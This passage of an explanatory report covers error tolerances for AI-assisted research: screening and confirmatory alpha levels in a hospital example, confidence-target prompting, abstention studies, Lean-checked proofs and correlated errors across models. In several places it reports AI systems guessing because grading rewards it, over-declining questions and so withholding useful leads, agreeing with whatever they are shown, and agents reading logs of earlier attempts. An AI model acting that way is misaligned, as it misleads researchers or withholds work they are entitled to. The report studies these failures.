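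The share of true hypotheses is harder to estimate than the costs, and it can matter more. In *The quest for an optimal alpha*, Miller and Ulrich (2019) compared alpha levels of 0.05 and 0.005 for a field that can test 10,000 participants in all. In one scenario, a true positive gains one point and a false positive loses one. If 10% of the hypotheses are true, researchers do best with 0.005 and about 135 participants per study. If 15% are true, they do best with 0.05 and about 70. In an earlier dispute, 72 authors had proposed moving the standard to 0.005 and 88 others had objected. Miller and Ulrich say their result should trouble both sides, because neither had specified the conditions its advice was meant for.

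Nobody knows the true share for the hospital's AI, but the hospital can estimate it from the leads it has already tested. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* mentions replication rates in similar studies as another basis for such estimates. Its title also raises the possibility of testing one hypothesis at several alpha levels instead of searching for a single best one. That would suit a finding with several users, for much the same reason that Jeffrey preferred giving probabilities to accepting or rejecting hypotheses.

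Very large datasets also need a stricter alpha, because with enough data a result that is "significant" at 0.05 can favour no effect over a real one. With 150 patients in each group and a real difference of half a standard deviation, the p-value will nearly always be tiny, and will fall between 0.04 and 0.05 only about 0.25% of the time. If there is no effect, it will fall in that range 1% of the time, so a p-value there is evidence for no effect. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. An AI that searches millions of records will often get such results unless someone lowers alpha as the dataset grows.

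Some costs are hard to express in a common unit. A hospital that is unwilling to put a dollar value on a kidney injury can instead cap the rate of the error it fears most, then make the other error as rare as that cap allows. In *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) use a similar cap in a method for choosing which patients to treat, limiting the share of treated patients who get less than a worthwhile benefit. For lists of findings, they recommend controlling the FDR during discovery and the stricter family-wise error rate for confirmatory claims. Setting a cap still requires a judgement about costs, but a committee may find that judgement easier to agree on.

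Drug trials have long allowed different error rates at different stages. Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug shows enough promise for a larger study, often allow a 10% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, and sometimes 20%. Phase 3 trials, which regulators rely on when they approve a drug, usually allow 2.5%. As in drug discovery, a later check catches most of the useless drugs that get through, though here it adds the cost of a phase 3 trial, while a good drug that fails phase 2 may never get another chance.

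### A thousand hypotheses, two stages

The hospital can copy this arrangement. It puts all 1,000 hypotheses through a lenient screen, then uses new records to run a strict confirmatory test on those that pass. As before, 50 of the hypotheses are true.

The screen has an alpha of 0.20 and a power of 0.95, so on average it passes 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 true hypotheses and 0.20 × 950 = 190 false ones. The FDR of this list is 80%, which would be unacceptable in a journal but is well below the 95% that the hospital can tolerate for leads.

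The confirmatory test has an alpha of 0.01 and power of 0.90. Of the 237.5 leads, it passes 0.90 × 47.5 = 42.75 true ones and 0.01 × 190 = 1.9 false ones. The FDR is now 1.9/44.65, or 4.3%, which is below the 9% limit for adopting a result.

The confirmatory test couldn't have done this alone. If the hospital had run it on all 1,000 hypotheses, the test would have passed 45 true ones and 9.5 false ones, for an FDR of 17%. The hospital would also have needed 1,000 confirmatory tests instead of about 238.

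Suppose the hospital makes the screen strict as well, with an alpha of 0.01 and a power of 0.50. Only 25 true hypotheses and 9.5 false ones get through, and the confirmatory test leaves 22.5 true findings and about 0.1 false ones. The FDR is very low, but the hospital has lost nearly half of the real effects it would otherwise have found. No later test can recover them, although the confirmatory test can still reject false leads that pass the screen.

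This is a good argument for a lenient first stage, and the usual one, but it leaves out the money. Each false lead costs $1,000 to test, as does each true lead that the confirmatory test misses. Each true finding brings in $20,000 after the cost of its test, and each false finding that the hospital adopts costs it $200,000.

| Screen | Confirmatory test | True findings | False findings | FDR | Net gain |
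|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.20, power 0.95 | Alpha 0.01, power 0.90 | 42.75 | 1.9 | 4.3% | $280,000 |
| Alpha 0.01, power 0.50 | Alpha 0.01, power 0.90 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 0.4% | $419,000 |
| Alpha 0.20, power 0.95 | Alpha 0.002, power 0.78 | 37 | 0.4 | 1.0% | $465,000 |

With these costs, the lenient screen followed by the 0.01 test finds almost twice as many real effects as the strict screen but earns less. A false lead costs $3,000 on average, which is $1,000 for the test plus $2,000 for the 1% chance that the lead passes and loses $200,000. At that cost, and with the confirmatory test missing one real effect in ten, a lead needs about a 14% chance of being true to be worth testing, but only 11% of the extra leads from the lenient screen are true.

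The remedy is to tighten the confirmatory test. With the same records, lowering its alpha from 0.01 to 0.002 reduces its power from 0.90 to about 0.78. The hospital misses nearly six more real effects but avoids most of the false adoptions, and the lenient screen now earns the most. The two tolerances have to be set together, because the more the hospital lets through at the screen, the stricter the confirmatory test has to be.

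The ranking depends on these figures. If a false adoption cost $20,000 instead of $200,000, the original lenient arrangement would earn $622,000 and the strict screen $436,000. If the strict screen had a power of 0.64 instead of 0.50, it would earn $544,000 even with the $200,000 loss, more than either of the others. A hospital that can't estimate its power and costs this closely has some reason to prefer the lenient screen, because it can tighten the confirmatory test later but can't recover leads it never saw.

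All of this assumes the two stages err independently. If they share a flaw, such as a misread column of doses, a false lead would pass both.

### Telling a model its tolerance

So far the tolerance has applied to statistical tests, but an AI analyst also makes claims without them, such as what a paper found or which of two explanations is more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess in such cases because developers train and grade them in ways that reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

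Their proposal is to write a confidence target, t, into the instructions. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, that a correct answer earns one point, that "I don't know" earns zero, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t), the cost threshold works out to exactly t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 0.9 means 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

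The penalty is the ratio of C to B. It would be 0.05 points for the hospital's leads and 10 points for a result that the pharmacist will adopt. Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical for a general benchmark to match its penalties to real harms, because those harms depend on the application and the users, but a hospital has only its own application to consider.

Without such instructions, some models guess more readily than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

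Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 60% of the other 40, it gives 24 wrong answers, so 71% of its answers are right. If the second guesses on 5% of them, it gives two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. The pharmacist could rely on the second model's answers but not on the first's. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate, and for exploratory work the model that guesses more often may be the more useful of the two.

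Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the hospital mostly can't move one model between these behaviours by changing t, though that would be ideal.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions of varying difficulty and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

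Other experiments have found a stronger response. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed that models have an internal sense of confidence that affects whether they answer. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions it declined ranged from 7% to 66.5%. They then instructed four models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Whether the models answered depended on both the threshold and their own confidence.

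The models didn't follow the threshold closely, though. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in that experiment when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and the model should have answered all of them. An AI that does this in exploratory work withholds leads the research team would have wanted. The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well.

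Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four frontier models in the Nature version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon's summary, the models declined more questions as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

Moon's experiments show how easily a tester can mistake a model's caution for obedience to a target. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models. At a target of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the target. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but the share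 fell by less than one percentage point.

These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the ones a hospital would probably use. Moon found the same pattern in eight others of up to 32 billion. Larger models may well do better, and a hospital can check by running the same questions at several targets. As the target rises, a model should answer a smaller share of the questions, and it should never answer one that it declined at a lower target.

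Better prompts can help a model decide which questions to answer, even if it doesn't follow a numerical instruction. *I-CALM* (2026) combines stated payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and guidance about truthfulness and humility. Its prompts reduced the share of false answers among those the models gave, and led the models to say "I don't know" in many cases where they would probably have been wrong.

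Training a model to follow the target stated in its prompt has proved hard. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a random target in each prompt and a reward that used the t/(1 − t) penalty. The model learned to decline more often in general, even at a target of zero, where it should always have answered, but it did not learn to respond to the target. Moon trained a model on targets of 0.5 and 0.9 and found that it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

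Wu and colleagues got better results when they left the target out. They trained the model to state its confidence along with each answer, and rewarded it when that confidence matched its real chance of being right. A simple rule outside the model then removed every answer whose stated confidence was below the target. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, there was a 90% chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, up from 72% before training. The skill partly carried over to factual questions, where the model got only about 6% of the answers right but was better than before at distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

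This is Jeffrey's division of labour, with the AI reporting a probability and the people who bear the consequences of errors applying the threshold. One run of the AI can then serve both stages, because the research team can keep every claim above 4.8% and the pharmacist only those above 91%. Raising the threshold also can't let more claims through, whereas it did with Moon's models when the threshold was in their instructions.

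However, the rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the confidence their models had stated, all ten models scored better on the hardest questions. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where declining every question scores zero. But no model scored above zero, because the models were far too confident.

The hospital can correct for overconfidence if it now knows which of the AI's past claims were true. If the AI was right about only 40% of the claims it rated at 90%, the hospital can treat a 90% rating from that AI as 40%. Moon corrected each model's own estimate of whether its answer was right in this way, then applied the target from outside the model. At a target of 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 0.9 they answered 4% and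 got 89% right.

The past claims have to resemble the new ones. When Moon derived the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models answered too many questions at a target of 0.75 and scored worse than if they had declined everything. The number of past claims matters too. For one model at the same target, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat declining everything, but 200 were enough. A hospital that wants to trust its AI's probabilities may therefore need a couple of hundred earlier hypotheses that it has since tested properly, including some the AI thought unlikely.

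## How much error exploration can carry

The hospital's 4.8% threshold for following up a lead is based on an analyst always being free to do the work for $1,000. But only a few people know the records well enough, and an AI can produce enough leads overnight to keep them busy for a year. When there are more leads than they can check, checking a false one costs the hospital more than $1,000, because it also loses whatever they would have found by checking a better one. The amount of error we can allow in exploration therefore depends on what a check costs, how many checks people can make, and how often a check gives the right answer.

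### When there are more leads than checks

The lenient screen in the two-stage example passes about 238 of the AI's 1,000 hypotheses, and 47 or 48 of those are true. Suppose the analysts have time to check 60. If they choose them in no particular order, about one in five, or 12, will be true. The other 35 or so true hypotheses go unchecked, so patients are no better off than if the AI had missed them.

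When an unordered list is longer than the number of checks, the expected number of real effects that the analysts reach is

number of checks × (1 − FDR).

The length of the list doesn't matter. If the AI adds another 100 real effects and 400 false ones, the analysts still reach 12.

A stricter screen, with an alpha of 0.01, does better on the same records. Its power is about 0.64, and it produces a list of about 41 leads, which the analysts can finish. Keeping the long list, ranking it by p-value and starting at the top is better still.

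| Which leads the analysts check | Leads checked | Real effects reached |
|---|---|---|
| 60 from the lenient list, in no order | 60 | 12 |
| All leads from a screen with an alpha of 0.01 | 41 | 32 |
| The 60 with the lowest p-values | 60 | 37 |

The 60th-ranked lead has about a 21% chance of being true, so a hospital that can check only 60 leads should turn down one with a 10% chance, even though that is about twice the 4.8% threshold.

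For leads that an AI took from the literature or thought up itself, analysts may have no p-values to rank by, only the AI's stated confidence. If the AI is 90% confident in every lead, the analysts are back to picking at random.

### When the check makes mistakes

A check also limits the exploratory error rate by letting some false leads through. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that a lead is true divided by the chance that it is false:

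odds after the check = odds before × (share of true leads that pass ÷ share of false leads that pass).

The pharmacist needs a 91% chance, or odds of 10 to 1, that a finding is true. The table shows how many false leads the exploratory list can contain while the findings that pass the check still meet that standard. The figures for the expert reader are invented, and the two tests come from the two-stage example.

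| Check | True leads that pass | False leads that pass | Largest tolerable share of false leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert reads the AI's report | 95% | 10% | 49% |
| Confirmatory test, alpha 0.01 | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| Confirmatory test, alpha 0.002 | 78% | 0.2% | 97.5% |

People do much of their checking of AI output by reading it. Even a reader who catches nine in ten false leads can make a list safe for the pharmacist only if about half of the leads were true to begin with.

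### Choosing leads freely

Analysts may not want to follow the ranking. Someone who knows kidneys might notice that the second, third and fourth leads involve the same class of drug, and prefer them to the first. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, think a statistical method for exploration should allow this. They want it to be mild (it accepts some false positives), flexible (researchers can pick the findings they like) and post hoc (they can make these choices after seeing the data).

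Methods that control the family-wise error rate are too strict for exploration. Methods that control the false discovery rate (FDR) are more lenient, but their guarantee covers the whole list of findings, not a selection from it. If a list of 100 findings contains five false ones and a researcher picks the ten most surprising, all five may be among those ten.

Goeman and Solari reverse the procedure. The researcher picks any set of findings, and the method gives an upper limit on how many of them are false, with 95% confidence. Suppose three drug pairs, A, B and C, have p-values of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.07 for kidney injury, in independent tests. The method tests each pair alone and also tests every combination, where the hypothesis is that no drug pair in the combination has an effect. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives these results:

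| Hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|
| A has no effect | 0.01 |
| B has no effect | 0.06 |
| C has no effect | 0.07 |
| Neither A nor B has an effect | 0.005 |
| Neither A nor C has an effect | 0.006 |
| Neither B nor C has an effect | 0.027 |
| None of the three has an effect | 0.003 |

The method rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value and those of all larger combinations that include it are below 0.05. Here it rejects everything except "B has no effect" and "C has no effect". An analyst who follows up B and C can be confident that at least one effect is real, but not which one. An analyst who follows up all three can be confident that at least two are real. In general, the limit on the number of false findings in a chosen set is the size of the largest combination within it that the method did not reject.

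The analyst can choose after looking at the results because all the limits are correct if one particular test is. The method tests every combination of drug pairs, including the one made up of exactly the pairs with no effect, although nobody knows which pairs those are. There is at least a 95% chance that the test correctly fails to reject that combination. In that case, the method can't wrongly reject any smaller combination within it either, so every limit is correct.

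Researchers have to list all the hypotheses before they start, so the guarantee doesn't cover an idea that the AI has after seeing the first thousand results. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three hypotheses make seven, but 1,000 make more than any computer could test one by one. Goeman and Solari offer shortcuts that avoid this for some kinds of test.

### Mathematics, where the check can be exact

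Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer rejects wrong proofs, so an AI could produce a thousand of them for every right one and waste only computing time.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced nothing worth posting on more than nine in ten of them, but no mathematician had to read those attempts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000, which may well be less than the cost of having an expert read the manuscript.

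About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew the next day did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Seventeen out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that people had found in four days.

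Even with Lean code, someone has to read part of the work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that the computer can check whether the proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement matches the one in the paper. Its example is a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean would reject every attempted proof, which would expose this slip. If a slip instead made the statement too easy to prove, the proof would pass.

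Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said that it did. For one paper, on a conjecture from 1960, the code covers only Corollary 5.4. A reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem has been checked, when only the corollary has.

The human part of the check is therefore to read a statement, which is usually much less work than reading a proof. The statement of one of OpenAI's results about the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines. The crucial definitions in another company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines, and in November Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Running the code can also be a problem. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran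 out of memory on the blogger's computer, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores.

### Laboratory science, where the check is slow

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck. AI agents make ideas easy to generate, but cells still take time to grow and chemical reactions to finish, and many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. A laboratory that can test 20 leads a month would need more than four years to test 1,000. The essay calls for public investment in test facilities and automated laboratories, but notes that automation can't make cells grow faster.

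In such a field, an AI that ranks leads well is more useful than one that produces many. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random from the five would include both 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which of its product's successes to report.

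### How often AI systems are wrong when they explore

*Kosmos* gives error rates for different kinds of statement. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets the other two | 57.9% |

The synthesis percentage comes from 11 accurate statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Still, the difference in accuracy is large enough to help a reviewer with little time decide what to check. Checking only the 19 synthesis statements would have found eight of the 21 errors, compared with about four for 19 statements chosen at random.

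Errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several statements. If a conclusion needs three data analyses and one synthesis to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.855³ × 0.579, or 36%, which is far too low for the pharmacist. But research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that its findings from one long run would have taken them about six months, so a report with one wrong statement in five may still be worth using for them.

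New hypotheses are hard to score because nobody knows the right answer yet. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, avoided this problem by asking AI agents to rediscover published findings about language models. Each agent received a paper's research question but not its experimental design or conclusion. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 48% of the findings, and 52% of its claims matched the paper. The researchers ran most of the experiments in August 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

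The results varied a great deal between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 out of 100 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Someone who had run it only once could not have known which kind of run it was.

The agents made most of their errors in planning the research and drawing conclusions, rather than in writing or running the code. One task was based on a study of racial bias in medical predictions by language models. The human researchers first removed every hint of race from the patient notes, then added a single racial label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other hints, so they had no baseline free of racial information, and even perfect code could not have fixed that. Claude Code scored zero on this task.

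Both evaluations suggest that reviewers should spend their time on the plan and the interpretation. Reading the plan before the run also saves work, because the reviewer can reject a bad design before it produces fifty leads.

### Do hallucinations help discovery?

Some errors in exploratory work might even be useful. United Nations University's *The Serendipity of AI*, a blog post, argues that AI hallucinations can reveal hidden connections and start new lines of research. Its best-known example is David Baker's laboratory, which used AI to design millions of proteins that don't exist in nature. Those designs led to patents and more than 20 companies. The post also mentions James Collins's team, which uses AI to generate new molecular structures in the search for antibiotics.

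The design for a new protein is a proposal rather than a mistake, and a laboratory can make the protein to see whether it works. An invented citation and a false report that a drug reduces scarring are both statements about the world, and people build on such statements, often without checking them.

The post is more persuasive as an argument for unusual proposals. Google DeepMind's researchers rightly note that agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. A hospital that punished its AI for every failed hypothesis would soon get only safe ones. But an AI can label an unlikely idea as unlikely when it proposes it, and presenting the idea as fact doesn't make it more original.

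FIRE-Bench provides some evidence on how often wrong claims are interesting. Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' false claims by type and found that between 76% and 95% of them, depending on the agent, contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives, so a reviewer would have had to read at least nine false claims, on average, to find one. The benchmark can't show whether any of those alternatives were true, and it wasn't designed to reward new discoveries.

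The other errors do damage, for example when an early mistake steers the work that follows. In *Failing Faster, Learning Better*, Crabtree, Gonzalez-Rostani and Kim imagine a team that studies how a political party talks about immigration and discovers after six months that its categories mix up economic and cultural arguments. By then the flawed measure is already in the analysis and the charts. They think AI can help because it makes a measure much easier to revise. They also warn that language models tend to agree with whatever they are shown, so polished but weak ideas can survive longer unless some agents are assigned to attack them.

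A lucky measurement can mislead an AI in the same way. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, had AI agents search for the best mixture of 40 ingredients using noisy measurements. Suppose an agent in such a search measures 50 equally good mixtures once each, and the noise has a standard deviation of five points. The best reading will be about 11 points too high on average. If the agent plans its next experiments around that mixture, it is following noise, which a second measurement would usually have revealed.

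False leads also crowd out better ones, as the analysts with 60 checks found. Common ways of scoring AI systems can hide this problem. In another of Rowstron and Chadha's tests, agents had to discover the hidden laws of invented worlds, and the score didn't penalise false laws. An agent that found three laws and made up two more could tie with an agent that found three and stopped, even though in a laboratory someone would have to test the two false ones.

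Finally, people and AI systems repeat errors as facts. The sign error in OpenAI's release spread to two other papers in that release, and invented references have appeared in hundreds of published papers. So exploratory work can tolerate many wrong proposals, but far fewer wrong statements about what is already known or what the data contain.

### What no stage should tolerate

Some behaviour has no acceptable rate even in exploration, because it defeats the later check or does harm before anyone can make one.

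- Invented data: A false lead from real records costs one check. Invented records can support the same false finding in every later analysis that uses them, and a reviewer who reruns the code will get the same answer.
- Hidden attempts: Nobody can interpret the best of 1,000 p-values without knowing about the other 999. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 AI research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The record should also show what the AI read. Some of Rowstron and Chadha's agents looked through logs of earlier attempts when they could, which meant that their runs were no longer independent.
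- Unlabelled guesses: A guess that the AI labels as a guess is a lead, and the analysts can rank it accordingly. Scientists value AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, partly because it reports its confidence in each part of a prediction.
- Harmful actions: A later test can reject a false hypothesis, but it can't undo a change to a patient's prescription. An AI that explores the hospital's records should work on a copy and have no power to alter treatment. The blogger who tested Anthropic's proof ran it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

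The hospital can't guarantee that none of this will happen. A tolerance of zero means that a single case stops the run and holds back its results until someone finds out how far the problem goes. One more false lead among 190 wouldn't justify that.

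## Moving a finding from exploration to confirmation

The overnight search left the pharmacist with one drug pair and a p-value of 0.001, and more work on the same records can't make that p-value more trustworthy. The pair now needs promotion, the step that moves a finding from exploration to a confirmatory test, and most of the work in that step comes before anyone opens new data.

1. Freeze the claim. The hospital writes down which patients, drugs and outcome it means, what it will compare them with, and the smallest effect that would matter. If the claim is only that the pair "harms the kidneys", the AI can check five kidney measures in the new records and report whichever one rose, much as the biomedical researcher did with five health outcomes.
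2. Record how many alternatives the AI tried, including other definitions of kidney injury and runs that someone abandoned. This history doesn't change the false positive rate of a test on new records, but it does change what a pass means. In the two-stage example, a finding that passes the confirmatory test has a 4.3% chance of being false if it came through the screen, and a 17% chance if the hospital tested all 1,000 hypotheses directly. Someone who sees only the pass can't tell which figure applies.
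3. Fix the test and the decision rule. The plan covers exclusions, missing values, the significance level, and what the pharmacist will do after each possible result. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which freedom over just five common choices, such as whether to add more observations, raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%. And if a hospital sets its level at 0.01, gets a p-value of 0.03 and acts anyway, its real level was at least 0.03.
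4. Obtain data the AI has not seen. The records should come from new patients or another hospital, and stay off the machine that runs the AI's code. Otherwise the test may just repeat the coincidence that suggested the claim, as with De Groot's die.
5. Run the test once. If the hospital tries a false lead on up to ten new batches of records at the 0.01 level and stops at the first success, it has a nearly 10% chance of getting one. A run that crashes before giving a result is a different matter, and the plan should set out when someone may restart it.
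6. Report whatever comes out. If only successes reach the record, nobody can work out how often the AI's leads are true, and the hospital needs that figure to set its tolerances and to correct the AI's stated confidence.

A search tends to pick out estimates that are too high, which makes it easy to collect too little new data when testing them. Suppose the drug pair's true effect is two standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate). To reach a p-value of 0.001, the estimate must be about 3.3 standard errors above zero, or 65% too high. Someone who takes that estimate as the true effect will expect a new test of the same size to have a 76% chance of detecting the effect at the 0.01 level. The actual chance is 28%, so the test would probably miss a real danger. The hospital should instead collect enough data to detect the smallest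 effect that matters.

A lead that fails can go back to exploration. If the AI then notices that the effect appears in patients over 65, that is a new claim and needs another set of new records.

### When both stages share a flaw

These steps do little about a mistake that affects both stages, and the two-stage example assumed there weren't any.

Suppose instead that 10% of the 190 false leads, or 19, come from a flaw in code that the hospital uses at both stages, such as a column of doses in the wrong unit. The flaw produces the same false effect in the new records, so all 19 pass the confirmatory test. Of the other 171, 1% pass by chance, which adds 1.7. The pharmacist receives about 20.7 false findings instead of 1.9, along with the same 42.75 true ones, so about 33% of the list is false.

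| False leads that come from the shared flaw | False findings at the end | Share of the final list that is false | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 4.3% | $280,000 gain |
| 1% | 3.8 | 8.1% | $96,000 loss |
| 5% | 11.3 | 21% | $1.6 million loss |
| 10% | 20.7 | 33% | $3.5 million loss |

The hospital's limit for adopting findings was about 9%, and three flawed leads out of 190 are enough to exceed it. A stricter test doesn't help. If a tenth of the false leads are flawed, lowering alpha from 0.01 to 0.002 removes only 1.4 false findings but also removes nearly six true ones, so the false share rises slightly, to 34%.

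This is why a second run by the same AI on the same code is weak confirmation. If the records are also the same, true and false leads both pass again, so passing doesn't change the odds that a lead is true. The rerun can't show that the code was wrong, but it may show that the result depended on a random choice or a failed run. Checking for that is useful when agents vary as much between runs as Claude Code did in FIRE-Bench.

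Running the same code on new records is better, but the flaw removes most of the benefit. Without the flaw, 90% of true leads and 1% of false ones pass, so a pass multiplies the odds that a lead is true by 90. With it, about 11% of false leads pass and the multiplier falls to about 8. The hypothetical expert who only read the AI's report had a multiplier of 9.5.

The hospital could ask a different AI to check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how well this works by having pairs of language models judge the same claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is

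p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. If the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, both accept 5%, ten times as many.

The correlation doesn't have to be high to cause problems. In the hospital's example with 19 flawed leads, it works out to only about 0.23. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of different models, and in the worst case 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped less than people tend to assume, and the accuracy of each model mattered more. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their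 answers, choosing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

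So the confirmatory stage should differ from the exploratory one in as many ways as is practical. Someone can write new code from the frozen claim without seeing the old code, and take the doses from the pharmacy's system instead of the research file. The hospital can also run the analysis on a drug pair that doctors know to be harmless. If the AI finds kidney damage there too, something is wrong. These checks would need to catch about 17 of the 19 flawed leads to bring the list back under the 9% limit.

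### Preregistration when the AI's answers are the data

Unseen data is harder to get when an AI produces it. Suppose the hospital has a language model read doctors' notes and decide which patients had a kidney injury. Anyone can query a released model as often as they like, so a researcher could try forty prompts before registering the one that gave the result they wanted.

Vaccaro's 2026 template for experiments with AI agents deals with this mainly through disclosure. Researchers state the model version, prompts and history of trials, as well as what counts as a valid answer and how they will handle refusals. If a second model grades the answers, they register its version and prompt too. To show that a result holds across several models or prompts, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards, so that nobody can report only those that agree.

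The template also allows plans that adapt, but researchers must set the rules before seeing pilot results. A researcher might register that the prompt will get 500 more tokens (short pieces of text) of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and that the questions will come from a harder reserve set if it is above 90%. Finally, researchers attest that they haven't started collecting data.

Preregistration seems more necessary when experiments are cheap, as Vaccaro argues, because cost no longer stops anyone from searching for a setup that works. Vaccaro is answering Horton and other economists, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Sharing the code doesn't remove the need for preregistration, because a reader who reruns it gets the published result and learns nothing about the 39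 prompts that failed.

But the template relies on researchers to disclose those 39 prompts. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie, and hopes that a dated record will make lying riskier.

### Testing on the next model released

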